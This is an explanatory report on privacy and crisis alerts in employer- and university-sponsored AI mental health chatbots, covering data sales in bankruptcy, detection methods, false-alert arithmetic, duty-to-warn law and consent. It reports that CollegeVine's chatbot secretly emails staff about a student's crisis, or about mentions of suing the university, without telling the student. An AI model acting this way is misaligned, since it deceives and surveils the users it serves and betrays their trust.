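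A company that holds users' chats may try to sell them if it goes bankrupt, as Character.AI did in 2026. Character.AI is a consumer service with no sponsors, on which people talk to invented characters, including "therapists." In November, 42 attorneys general objected to its plan to auction the platform together with the chats from more than 21 million US accounts. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), these included conversations about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address, and with a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. The company's privacy policy had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," but the buyer would not have had to follow that policy or delete data when users asked.

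The lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was created the day before Character.AI selected its offer. Character.AI later disclosed that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bidder, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It says that the chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the data of users under 18 are not included. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

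Some companies warn their users about such sales. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that every privacy statement of the genetic testing company 23andMe since 2007 had told customers that a sale could include their data and that the buyer would have to follow the statement. Lyra has told its users that a sale could include their data, but has not assured them that the buyer would have to follow its privacy statement.

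If the vendor of a sponsored chatbot were sold, the sponsor would not ordinarily receive the chatbot's records. The greater danger is a buyer that sells other products to employers, such as background checks. A sponsor could reduce this risk with a contract that requires the vendor to delete conversations before any sale.

An employer's data can also be sold if the employer goes bankrupt. In August 2026, Spirit Airlines accepted Google's $10 million bid for company data that included 100 million emails, 500 million Teams messaging records and personnel records on 175,658 employees, according to PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for $10 million* (2026). Spirit must have identifying details removed before Google receives the data, but PPC Land notes that the contract defines this removal in terms of consumers, which leaves the protection of employees less clear. Such a sale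 could include emails in which a human resources department discussed someone's breakdown.

### Whether sponsors have misused the data

No documented case exists of a sponsor using ordinary data from an AI mental health tool against a user. In the Mozilla Foundation's article, computer scientist Daniel Aranki describes a hypothetical employer that divides bonuses between departments according to their mental health data.

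The closest known case involves a telephone helpline with human counselors. In July 2024 the BBC alleged that Health Assured, a British EAP provider, had let corporate clients listen to confidential calls without the callers' knowledge. The company called this "categorically untrue." It said it had let qualified counselors who were applying for jobs briefly observe calls, without information that would identify the callers (Browne, 2024, *Health Assured denies report it breached confidentiality of callers*). The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy temporarily suspended the service's accreditation (Roberts, 2026, *EAPA publishes results of Health Assured investigation*). The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2024), confirmed that it had made enquiries.

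In March 2026, the trade body EAPA UK published its conclusions in *BBC File on 4 Allegations*, which does not name the company. EAPA UK's board found that "a few aspects" of the provider's actions fell short of its standards on confidentiality and informed consent. It asked for an independent audit and expected to take no further action. Health & Protection's *EAPA finds Health Assured did not meet expected ethical standards* reports that Health Assured did not dispute the findings. EAPA UK did not specify which actions it meant, so its ruling does not establish that clients listened in. Nobody has alleged that an employer punished a caller for what it heard.

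The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring. A manager who passes over an employee because their name appeared on a dashboard has no reason to record the reason, and the employee will probably never find out. Sponsored chatbots are also still uncommon. Misuse is probably rare, but a fair amount could happen before anyone noticed.

### Two hard cases

If a vendor reports that a team of twelve, all of whom use the chatbot, is in serious distress, the report may be very useful to the employer even without names, because the cause could be an impossible workload or a bullying manager. Kyan gives this as its reason for sharing statistics with employers. But a high enough average score also reveals information about everyone in the team. If the average is 20 out of 27, at least eight of the twelve must have scored 10 or more, the usual cut-off for possible depression, so their manager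 could reasonably suspect any one of them.

Such a report is surveillance by the definition above, but it can be justified if it goes to the right recipient. An occupational health team could look into the workload without knowing each person's score. The manager of the twelve people is the worst recipient, because the manager assigns their work, writes their reviews, and may be causing the problem.

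A manager who can see only that an employee used the chatbot learns much less than one who sees a score, because people open these apps to sleep better, to earn a reward or out of curiosity. Use reveals almost nothing when most of the company uses the app, but the manager may draw conclusions if only one employee in twenty does and this one started the day after a bad review. The experiments on promotion and burnout give some reason to worry about those conclusions, although they involved a disclosed illness, not app use.

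A list of users is also surveillance, and the justification for it is weak. An employer that wants to stop paying for unused licenses only needs to know how many there are. Kyan gives employees access through invitation codes, and the University of the Western Cape lets its students choose a pseudonym.

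## Crisis events: how they are detected and who is told

A vendor that normally sends the sponsor only statistics may send it a user's name after a crisis event, which is a message or score that the chatbot or a human reviewer classes as a sign of serious risk to the user or someone else. Either may wrongly flag a user who quotes a bleak song lyric, or miss one who has decided to die and writes calmly about finding a new home for the cat.

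### How a message gets the label

The simplest detector is a list of topics and phrases. Mainstay, which makes chatbots that answer students' text messages about college life, lets each college choose its own sensitive topics. Mainstay's *40% of students don't get assistance for their mental health issues* (2019) gives the example of a student who texts "I feel depressed." The chatbot replies with the counseling department's number and alerts staff. A list is easy to check, but it misses people who phrase things differently and flags people who use the same words about something minor, such as a football score.

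A classifier, which is software that has learned from examples to estimate what a message means, can take context into account. CollegeVine uses one in its chatbot, which answers questions about campus services. CollegeVine's *Mental health and safety escalations* gives the example "I just can't keep going like this," which the software treats like an explicit statement of crisis even though it contains no clinical word. A student who is tired of an organic chemistry course could write the same sentence.

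Wysa uses both methods. Its software looks for medical and emergency words, and Wysa added risk classification by a large language model to its privacy policy in December 2025, according to its published change log.

Questionnaires are another way to detect a crisis. The last question of the PHQ-9 asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, so one answer can raise concern even when the total score is low. Wysa (2023) uses such answers in Wysa Assure, a version of the chatbot that the insurer Swiss Re distributes to organizations. If an answer is alarming, the app directs the user to emergency helplines, according to the privacy policy as revised in May 2026. In the Wayhaven trial, Reyes-Portillo and colleagues measured depression with the PHQ-8, which can't detect this risk because it leaves out the question about death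 and self-harm.

An SOS button lets the user decide what counts as a crisis, without relying on software to detect one. Wayhaven and Wysa both have one. Wayhaven's is at the top of every screen and connects students to 988, the US suicide and crisis line, or to the Crisis Text Line. Wysa's *Mitigating employee mental health risk with AI*, a presentation for employers from about 2023, also lists daily mood scores as a trigger, though a run of bad days is weak evidence of danger.

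Some vendors then have a person check the result, which helps only if the software gives that person the right information. Common Sense Media worked with a Stanford psychiatry lab to test Alongside, a chatbot that American school districts buy (*AI Mental Health Apps*, 2026). The software labeled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None," so a school counselor who relied on the dashboard might have missed it.

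### Four different dangers

Someone with passive suicidal thoughts wishes not to wake up, or feels that others would be better off without them, but has no plan to die. They usually need a careful conversation, a few direct questions and an offer of counseling. Someone with active intent has a method or a time in mind and needs another person immediately, and sometimes an ambulance. Passive thoughts can become active, so a clinician asks about plans before deciding what to do. CollegeVine's chatbot alerts staff without asking the student any clarifying questions.

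A threat to someone else calls for a different response, because the person at risk may not know about it. The obvious people to tell are the potential victim and the police.

When a user discloses abuse, the user is often the victim. Adults can usually decide whether to report it, but clinicians in the United States must report suspected child abuse to the authorities. An automatic alert to the sponsor could harm the victim. If an employee writes that her manager assaulted her, the alert may reach that manager or a colleague who will protect him.

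CollegeVine's chatbot alerts staff to suicidal language and threats, but also to hunger, housing problems, harassment and any reference to an attorney. A university can add triggers but can't switch these off. If a student asks the chatbot about suing the university, the university may therefore get an email about it.

The four dangers also differ in how much a sponsor can do about them. An employer can protect its staff from a colleague who has threatened to bring a gun to the office, because it controls the building. It can do much less to help an employee who has passive suicidal thoughts after a divorce, and a counselor could provide that help better.

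### How many alerts are wrong

Even a good classifier produces many false alerts when few users are in crisis. Suppose 1,000 employees use a chatbot and 2% of them, or 20 people, are in crisis. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% catches 90% of those in crisis, or 18 people, and misses two. If its specificity is 98%, it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 980 employees, or about 20 people.

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern someone in crisis. Here it is 18 ÷ (18 + 19.6), or 48%, so slightly more than half of the alerts are false. If only 0.5% of users are in crisis, the same classifier catches 4.5 people on average and wrongly flags 19.9, and the positive predictive value falls to 18%. A sponsor that persuades more healthy employees to try the chatbot will therefore receive less reliable alerts.

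These figures are per person, but a classifier may check every message. Users at the University of the Western Cape averaged about seven sessions with Wysa, or roughly 200 messages each at 30 messages a session. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the chance that a user who is not in crisis gets at least one false alert is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. That would be about 178 of the 980 people. Even if the classifier still caught 18 of the 20 real crises, fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged would be in crisis. In practice the errors would probably cluster among users with a dark sense of humor, so fewer people would get false alerts, but some would get several.

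Human review can remove most false alerts. In the first example, a reviewer who keeps 95% of the true alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones would pass on about 17 true alerts and two false ones, raising the positive predictive value to about 90%. But review would also add roughly one missed crisis and require a stranger to read the conversations of about 38 people.

Researchers compared an automated monitor for AI conversations with expert human raters. The monitor was more than 90% accurate for every type of risk they examined and particularly good at detecting self-harm, but its sensitivity ranged from 55% to 100% depending on the type of risk. At 55%, it would find 11 of the 20 people in the example and miss nine. Overall accuracy can be high despite such failures, because if 2% of users are in crisis, software that never raised an alert would be right about 98% of users.

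Developers often test their classifiers on simulated conversations because real ones are private and hard to obtain. The simulations usually include far more crises than a workplace would, which makes the alerts look more reliable than they would be in use. To estimate how many of its own alerts will be correct, a sponsor needs figures from a similar group of real users.

Whether an alert is "false" also depends on what the sponsor is looking for. If the sponsor wants to know only about active intent, an alert about an employee with passive suicidal thoughts is false, even though the employee might still welcome a call. CollegeVine openly prefers too many alerts to too few and counts an unnecessary one as "a few minutes of staff time." That preference is reasonable if a counselor makes a friendly call, since a missed crisis can end in death. But it ignores the loss of privacy for the student,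 whose name and supposed state of mind are now in a university inbox.

### Vendors that send alerts to their own staff or to a clinician

Lyra AI sends alerts to people who work for the vendor. Under Lyra Health's privacy policy, updated in September 2026, the software notifies a person when it detects a "high alert" situation. At the launch in October 2025, Lyra Health promised to connect such users quickly with its own 24-hour care team. Lyra may already have the user's home address, which would let it send emergency help without phoning the employer.

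Lyra may disclose stored information to "external parties" in an emergency, or to protect someone's safety, if it believes in good faith that this is appropriate. It does not exclude employers from those parties, so it could tell the employer.

This is close to how a traditional EAP handles a crisis. The staff counseling program at the University of Oxford notifies the emergency services when an employee is at immediate risk, if it is safe to do so.

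Grow Therapy, which connects clients with therapists, alerts the client's own therapist when its chatbot detects a possible risk. According to the company's *Safety guardrails*, the chatbot also stops the conversation, and the therapist decides whether the client can use it again. The alert goes out even if the client has turned on a private mode that normally hides conversations from the therapist. The therapist knows the client and has no power over the client's job, but the client loses access to the chatbot during a possible crisis.

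Wayhaven's procedure is less clear. In its App Store listing, copyrighted 2025, Storymine warns that a person may read conversations that point to serious danger and then "take appropriate safety measures." Storymine doesn't say there who this person is or whether the measures include calling the university. In *Butler partners with free AI wellness coach Wayhaven*, Norrod quotes the Butler official in charge as promising that the AI coaches "will always direct back to a human." That could simply mean giving the student a phone number. Schafler reports that Wayhaven can refer Houston students to the counseling center's 24-hour crisis line and to 988.

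Neither university describes Wayhaven sending alerts to university staff. Such an alert could probably identify the student, because students at both universities sign in with university credentials. Students may not realize this. Wake Forest's student newspaper, Old Gold & Black, called Wayhaven "anonymous."

### Vendors that alert the sponsor

TalkLife Workplace, a peer-support platform where employees write to one another under usernames, makes the most explicit offer to employers. Software and human moderators watch for signs of danger. TalkLife's *What happens in a wellbeing crisis on a peer support platform?*, an undated page that was online in June 2026, gives a timetable. The software flags a post in about 7.5 seconds, a reviewer assesses it in under a minute, and a safeguarding specialist opens a private conversation in under two minutes. If the contract includes real-time reporting,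 the employer typically hears by phone and email within five minutes and also receives the case documentation.

If the vendor's own figures are right, the employer may hear of the crisis only about three minutes after the specialist starts talking to the employee, possibly before the specialist knows how serious it is.

TalkLife doesn't specify on that page whether the employer receives a name. It promises to protect members' anonymity "in the peer community," which need not mean anonymity from the employer. TalkLife's *How employers measure* says that the figures employers receive do not identify individuals "unless a separate safeguarding escalation applies under your protocol." This suggests that an alert can identify the employee. In May 2024, Lakehead University in Canada nevertheless told staff on its *TalkLife Workplace* page that the service was "Completely anonymous." Lakehead may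 not have bought real-time reporting, in which case the description could have been accurate.

Campus service chatbots also alert the sponsor, and students may be less likely to expect this because they use these chatbots to ask about deadlines and financial aid. CollegeVine, in an undated article that was online in June 2026, describes an email to university staff with the student's name, contact details from the university's records, a summary of the concern and an urgency level. The chatbot urges students to contact a human service but never tells them about the email. CollegeVine says this secrecy is meant to stop students from triggering alerts for attention and to spare them from worrying about whether their message reached anyone. The second reason is odd, because telling students that someone had received the message would end that worry.

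The email may also go unread for hours. CollegeVine advises universities to decide who will monitor the inbox at night, because the chatbot is available 24 hours a day.

Mainstay tells the student that it has received the message. In 2019 it advertised that alerts reached staff in less than five seconds. Mainstay (2026), a newer document dated March, confirms that the chatbot automatically passes sensitive situations to people but doesn't repeat the five-second figure. Mainstay now also uses generative AI to suggest replies in the emails that alert staff, so the answer a student receives from a staff member could have been drafted by AI.

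A third campus chatbot, EdSights, texts students during the term to ask how they are coping. If a reply passes a crisis threshold, university administrators receive an alert so they can contact the student, according to Campus ID News.

The strongest test results in favor of telling an institution about a crisis come from schools. Common Sense Media simulated crises on teenage test accounts with Alongside and with Sonar, a service where trained people take part in every conversation with a student. In both cases, a real person called the account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Common Sense Media thinks every such product should meet this standard, and rated Wysa "Unacceptable" for teenagers partly because it did not. But schools have a duty of care toward children, who also have guardians to call, while an adult employee has no guardian and the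 employer is a poor substitute for one.

### What Wysa's documents leave open

In version 7.2.0 of its privacy policy, dated June 5, 2026, Wysa tells users that if the chatbot detects something that seems like an emergency, "we may inform your Institution." The change log does not record when Wysa added this clause.

Employees cannot tell from Wysa's public documents whether their employer gets an alert. They would have to see the employer's contract with Wysa. Under Wysa's *End User Licence Agreement*, as it stood in February 2026, software checks messages to Wysa's human coaches for safety risks and shares them with the coach "and/or your Institution," depending on that contract. The same list of terms promises that the coach will not share the user's information without permission. If the agreement conflicts with the contract, the contract prevails. Not knowing whether the employer gets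 an alert also affects whether an employee can really agree to it.

Wysa defines "Institution" broadly enough to include hospitals, public bodies, universities and private employers. The clause makes sense for a health service, which can call a patient and offer treatment. One Wysa service automatically shares any sign of risk with the clinician or well-being adviser the institution has assigned to the user. It is less clear whether ordinary employers receive alerts about individuals.

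Wysa's material for employers suggests that they usually aren't told when a particular employee is in crisis. According to its 2023 presentation, Wysa directs a person in crisis to helplines, the EAP, a grounding exercise or the contacts in their own safety plan, and gives the employer statistics on how often this happens. Wysa Assure also withholds individual scores from the institution. The clause was probably written mainly for health services, but it doesn't exclude employers, and Wysa's chief psychologist has said the company makes an exception to its privacy rules when a user is at risk of harm.

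It is also unclear how Wysa would identify the person. Users don't have to register, and Wysa removes personal details from their messages. But several of its services involve information that could identify users. Users give emergency contact details before their first session with a human coach, and some institutions send Wysa their members' contact details. When an institution offers the chatbot through WhatsApp, it gives Wysa a unique identifier for each user. Wysa says this identifier cannot reveal who anyone is, but the institution that issued it could probably match it to a name.

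If a user only scanned a QR code and chose a nickname, Wysa may be able to tell the institution only that one of its members is in danger. The University of the Western Cape uses this kind of access. EDUCAUSE reports that nobody can connect students' conversations to their personal information, but it also quotes an article by university staff saying that high-risk cases "are referred to institutional counsellors or external crisis services." Both statements can be true if the app refers students by showing them a phone number, but if a counselor contacts the student, the conversations are not anonymous.

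### The clinician's duty to protect

Vendors and sponsors may defend these alerts by pointing to therapists' duty to warn others of danger. That duty comes from a killing in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

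In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a suit brought by the victim's parents, the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else. The duty also applies when, by their profession's standards, they should have determined this. Depending on the case, a therapist may have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps.

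California later narrowed the rule by statute. Therapists there now face liability only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and they can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. Other states have different rules, and the Texas Supreme Court, for example, refused to adopt such a duty in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999). English law generally allows clinicians to break confidentiality to prevent serious harm to others but does not impose a general duty to warn.

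The duty to warn falls on therapists because of their relationship with the patient. The *Tarasoff* court found that the campus police, who also knew of the threat, had no such duty. A chatbot is not a therapist, and courts have not settled whether its vendor could owe a similar duty. A licensed clinician who takes over the conversation after an alert is closer to a traditional therapist and may well owe one.

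The *Tarasoff* duty also concerns violence against other people, while many crisis events on these tools involve suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a young woman who had killed herself argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them. A California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to patients who are a danger only to themselves. Therapists still owe a suicidal patient competent care, which can include arranging a hospital admission or involving the family, but that duty comes from treating the patient and does not require the therapist to call an employer.

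It makes sense to tell an employer about a crisis when the employer can protect the victim. If an employee tells a vendor's clinician that he will attack a named colleague at work on Monday, the clinician should warn the colleague and the police, and would have good reason to call the employer's security staff as well. If the same employee says at two in the morning that he is thinking of killing himself at home, an ambulance or a relative could do anything the employer could, and sooner. Even when someone else is in danger, telling the institution may not be enough. Berkeley treated Poddar and also ran the police force that the psychologist alerted, but no one warned Tarasoff.

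## Whether a user can meaningfully consent to crisis sharing

Anyone who uses Wysa agrees to its privacy policy, including a line that allows the company to inform an institution of an apparent emergency. Most users have probably never read that line. If their agreement is still valid, the vendor has their permission to tell the sponsor; otherwise it needs another justification, such as an immediate danger to life. Philosophers and doctors have studied what makes consent valid, mostly for surgery and medical research.

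### What valid consent requires

A patient validly consents to an operation if the surgeon has told her what she needs to know, she understands it, she has the mental capacity to decide, and she decides voluntarily. Each condition raises difficulties for a sponsored chatbot.

Courts disagree about how much a surgeon must tell a patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one legal standard requires only what professionals customarily mention, while another requires whatever a reasonable patient would want to know. Vendors customarily mention much less than the second standard would require. A reasonable employee would want to know whether her name goes to her employer, who at the employer will read the alert, how often alerts are wrong and what the employer may do next.

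The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes capacity as the ability to make one particular decision, so someone may have the capacity for a simple choice but not for a complicated one.

Voluntariness is the hardest condition for a sponsor to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers define coercion roughly as threatening to make someone much worse off than she is, or ought to be, if she refuses. But consent can be in doubt even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose a doctor asks her own patient to join her study, and he worries that his care will suffer if he says no. Even if she has no such intention, many medical ethicists would consider his consent involuntary because he depends on her and can't rule out that risk.

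An employee whose employer offers a wellbeing tool is in a similar position. In research ethics, according to *Employees as Research Participants*, people are vulnerable subjects when their own employer runs the study, and their decision to join, refuse or withdraw should not affect promotion or performance reviews. The article rejects a complete ban on such research because a ban would also restrict employees' freedom.

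Holding out an arm is clear enough consent for a blood test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the standard for consent should be higher when an act is risky, private or likely to change someone's life, and when the person asking has a conflict of interest and little supervision. Telling an employer that an employee is suicidal meets most of these conditions.

Planned Parenthood's *Sexual Consent* provides a stricter test from sex education, in which consent must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific (FRIES). People can change their minds at any time, and saying yes to one thing doesn't mean saying yes to another. They should also do only what they want to do, not what they think others expect.

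The FRIES model requires consent to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Enthusiasm is an odd requirement for crisis alerts, because hardly anyone wants their employer to learn that they are suicidal, though some would accept it to get help. The model also doesn't list capacity as a separate requirement, and capacity matters a great deal in a crisis. Meaningful consent to crisis sharing is better understood as informed, specific and reversible agreement from someone who is able to decide and could refuse without penalty.

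### What workers told researchers

The main study of FRIES at work is by Chowdhary and colleagues, who recruited 15 participants from 10 organizations in the United States, Britain, Canada and India in August 2022. Six focus groups met online for about 90 minutes each, although last-minute rescheduling left one group with a single member. The researchers asked about consent in general, introduced FRIES, and then had participants imagine that their employer had adopted the app with the wearable sensor, called Amellio in the study. In this scenario, using Amellio is voluntary, but managers encourage it.

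The researchers sorted the obstacles to consent into four layers. One is the employer's power. Participants saw little guarantee of privacy at work and suspected that employers would put profit before wellbeing. Another is the effect of this power on workers, who may not know their rights, can't easily negotiate with the employer or hold it to account, and may feel pressured to agree.

The other two layers concern the technology, which collects sensitive data and may draw wrong or biased conclusions about a person's mood. Participants also found it hard to learn how such an app works, to change their minds after the first screen, or to refuse one kind of data collection without losing access to the app.

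The researchers showed the groups sketches of three possible remedies: a clearer consent screen, a government policy on employee health data, and a conversation in which workers could raise concerns with their manager and a developer. Some participants disliked the idea of this conversation. A union organizer compared it to "outing yourself as someone with concerns," and another participant would not raise certain objections for fear of revealing their autism to the manager.

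Some participants wanted the app to ask for separate consent for each function and remind people to review old choices. Others wanted an outside body to enforce the employer's promises, or a guarantee that nobody would suffer for saying no. One thought managers should not know who had signed up, and suggested employers could offer a $500 health allowance instead, without asking how people spent it. Another participant, a software developer, saw no coercion as long as the employer approached everyone and singled nobody out. The researchers say they don't know whether any of the proposed remedies would work.

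The study suggests reasons why consent might fail, but it can't show how common they are. All the participants were white or Asian and highly educated, and most worked in technology. The researchers also sought out people who had experience negotiating privacy under unequal power, and they introduced FRIES early, which gave participants the terms in which to criticize Amellio. A warehouse worker might be more or less worried than these participants.

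Amellio is also quite different from a chatbot, because a chatbot user chooses what to type and so has more control than someone wearing a sensor. The study did not describe Amellio as sending crisis alerts, so it offers no direct evidence about consent to them. The broader literature on workplace monitoring is consistent with the focus groups' responses. According to earlier research reviewed in *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), workers have little power to opt out and often can't tell how much their employer monitors.

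### The argument against consent

A critic of sponsor notification could turn these worries into an argument:

1. Consent is valid only if the person could refuse without a penalty.
2. Users of a sponsored chatbot cannot be sure that refusing is free of penalty.
3. They agree before they know what they will disclose.
4. They cannot withdraw once the vendor has told the sponsor.
5. So their consent to sponsor notification is usually defective.

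This argument concerns users who are a danger only to themselves. If an employee threatens to attack a colleague, the vendor doesn't need the employee's consent to warn someone.

### Whether users can refuse without a penalty

It is widely accepted that people must be able to refuse without a penalty, so whether their consent is valid depends heavily on what counts as a penalty. Suppose a university lets students use a chatbot only if they agree to crisis alerts. A student who refuses loses the chatbot, but she is no worse off than before the university bought it. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* points out that essentially all voluntary agreements come with conditions that people would sometimes prefer to do without.

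An example in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* helps distinguish pressure from temptation. Someone who badly needs money for the mortgage would find it very hard to turn down a million pounds for a sofa, yet the sale would be voluntary. If the owner sold it under threat of a beating, the sale would not be voluntary, even if the threat was easier to resist than the money. By this reasoning, losing access to the chatbot for refusing crisis sharing is not a penalty, but losing counseling that a student was already entitled to, or getting a worse performance review, would be.

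The critic's argument also has a gap, because an employee can be unsure about a penalty that doesn't exist. The doctor and patient example suggests that a reasonable fear can be enough to undermine consent. That conclusion is most convincing when the sponsor could easily remove the fear and hasn't.

Fear of refusing is more reasonable when the sponsor can see who refused. When using the chatbot counts as agreement, people refuse by not using it. About nine in ten workers in Founder Reports' survey had never used their employer's mental health benefits, so one more non-user would hardly stand out. The fear is more reasonable if a manager recommends the chatbot in person, or if employees have to tick "no" on a form that human resources can read. Higgins (2013) presents a hospital research policy under which supervisors and peers should not learn whether an employee has joined a study. A vendor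 could likewise keep users' answers about crisis alerts from the sponsor.

Some people will feel pressured even when no one is pressuring them, and Kean University's *Research in the Workplace* warns researchers that this perception alone can put employees' free choice in question. But feelings are an imperfect guide to actual pressure. *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care* reports that patients felt more coerced if they believed that refusing treatment would lead to involuntary admission or a visit from the police. Many studies also linked threats to feeling coerced, but some found no such link.

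Defenders of notification have a good reply to the claim that unequal power is enough to invalidate consent, because people sign employment contracts under the same imbalance and hardly anyone considers those contracts void. But this doesn't show that consent to crisis alerts is valid. An applicant who turns down a job loses only that job, while an employer can threaten the current salary of an employee who refuses alerts. The law also limits what workers can sign away. For example, an employer generally can't pay less than the minimum wage even if the worker agrees to it.

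Contracts are also a poor model for decisions about health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone who signs a contract to sell a car can't back out, but a patient who has agreed to an invasive procedure can still change her mind. Permission to reveal suicidal thoughts seems more like consent to a medical procedure than a contract to sell a car.

Another objection is that the chatbot is optional and people have free alternatives, such as a crisis line or a consumer chatbot. This makes it much easier to refuse. The alternatives don't have to be equally good for consent to be meaningful. A seriously ill patient can consent to a drug with terrible side effects even if she has no decent alternative. But people can only compare the alternatives if they know about the alerts, and a student who believes the chatbot is anonymous has no reason to look elsewhere.

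A sponsor could make the choice freer by letting people use the chatbot whether or not they agree to crisis alerts. Research ethics has a similar case, in which a poor patient can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Philosophers disagree about whether his consent is voluntary, but his choice would be freer if the investigators gave him the drug either way.

### Agreeing before there is anything to share

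Therapy patients also agree to limits on confidentiality before they know what they will disclose. Therapists normally explain these limits at the start, and most people would regard the patients' agreement as valid. Since 2018, US rules have allowed people who give blood in a medical trial to authorize its use in future studies without approving each one.

Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person giving it has not understood everything that the other side ought to disclose. They disagree with the standard view, described in their *Informed Consent*, that the person asking for consent must disclose certain information because valid consent requires the other person to understand it.

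Concealment can also prevent consent. Bromwich and Millum open with a 1963 experiment in which researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them the cells were cancerous. Even if the patients understood everything they were told, they didn't consent to being injected with cancer cells. A vendor that promises to "keep you safe" but doesn't disclose that it may call the user's employer makes a milder version of the same mistake. CollegeVine emails university staff about a student's crisis without telling the student, so it doesn't obtain consent to that email.

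Even with an honest notice, a chatbot user usually can't find out what will trigger an alert, whereas a therapy patient can ask, "If I tell you this, will you have to report it?" and then decide whether to go on. The user may believe she has agreed to share a suicide plan, when in practice she has also agreed to share a bad joke that the software flags by mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees, slightly more than half of the alerts were false. A vendor could reduce this problem by explaining in plain words what it counts as a crisis and having a clinician check each alert before anyone tells the sponsor.

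### Changing one's mind

Consent to crisis sharing isn't invalid just because a vendor can't make an employer forget what it has learned. People can validly consent to other things that can't be undone, such as having an appendix removed or publishing a memoir. A surgical patient is protected because she can stop the operation before it begins, so a chatbot user needs a similar chance to stop an alert.

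Current tools give users little chance to consent meaningfully to crisis sharing. Under TalkLife's timetable, an employer that has bought real-time reporting typically hears about a crisis within five minutes. Wysa lets users withdraw consent by contacting its data protection officer or customer support, but it promises to answer only within a month, which is too slow for someone in crisis. Users can also delete their conversations, but this doesn't cover data collected by a human well-being adviser in one of Wysa's services.

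Withdrawing consent can also draw attention. If an employee turns off crisis alerts late at night, a worried reviewer may suspect she is planning to hurt herself. Saha argues in The Fulcrum that consent isn't really reversible if opting out later raises questions.

Consent to sponsor notification is probably defective in most cases today, mainly because of how vendors ask for it. They often don't make clear that the sponsor may be told about a crisis, and they rarely give the user time to object. Vendors could fix both problems. It would be harder to reassure an international student whose home and right to stay in the country depend on the university, and for some of these students no promise may be enough.

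### Lessons from psychiatric advance directives

Some people want others to overrule them in a crisis. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person sets out while well how clinicians should treat her if she becomes too ill to decide. In a self-binding directive, also known as a Ulysses contract, she agrees in advance to hospital admission or treatment even if she objects at the time. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, which opposes their use for that group, retells the story behind the name, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without giving in to it. If people can bind themselves to treatment this way, it seems they should also be able to agree in advance to a phone call in a crisis.

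Many people who have been severely ill support self-binding directives. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analyzed answers from 565 people in a UK survey. They found that 82% were in favor, and most supporters explained that illness distorts their thinking. Among the 65 who were against, 40% said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. Real support may be lower, because fewer than 6% of the people who received the survey completed it, and respondents read at the start of the question that some people think such a directive is a good idea.

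Ticking a box when signing up for a chatbot has little in common with signing a self-binding directive. Most people in the survey had been hospitalized for their mental health and knew what a crisis was like for them, while a new chatbot user may never have had one. A directive is also a joint document, signed by the patient and a member of the treatment team, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*.

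The biggest difference is who receives the information. A directive gives instructions to clinicians, whose job is to treat the patient. *Why have I not been told about this?* reports that, in the same UK survey, interest in self-binding was associated with trust in mental health services. People who distrust their employer have no similar reason to give it advance permission. Others might want someone at work to know, such as an occupational health nurse who helped them through a previous crisis, and a vendor should respect that wish too.

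### When to ask

Users are usually calm when they sign up, but they are also in a hurry, and a crisis seems remote. During a crisis, they know what they have written and what an alert would reveal, but they may no longer be able to think through whether to consent.

*The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients* (Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues, 2023) used interviews to test how well 60 people hospitalized with depression in France understood information about treatment, saw how it applied to them, reasoned about the options and expressed a choice. By the usual cut-offs, 60% fell short on understanding, 53% on reasoning and 30% on seeing how the information applied to them. The 33 patients who had ever attempted suicide had a median reasoning score of 4 out of 8, compared with 7 for the others. Severe depression explained only part of the gap.

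These patients were ill enough to be in the hospital, and the study recorded past suicide attempts, which are different from current suicidal thoughts. Deciding whether to let a vendor call one's employer may also be simpler than weighing treatments. Some earlier studies found no loss of capacity in depressed people. Many people in crisis can therefore probably still decide, but software can't easily tell which ones. Aliyev, Vokoun and Lukas (2025) warn in *A pragmatic and ethical guide for addressing life‐sustaining treatments* that even patients who are alert and oriented may have seriously impaired capacity. So a user who writes clear, well-organized sentences may still be unable to make the decision.

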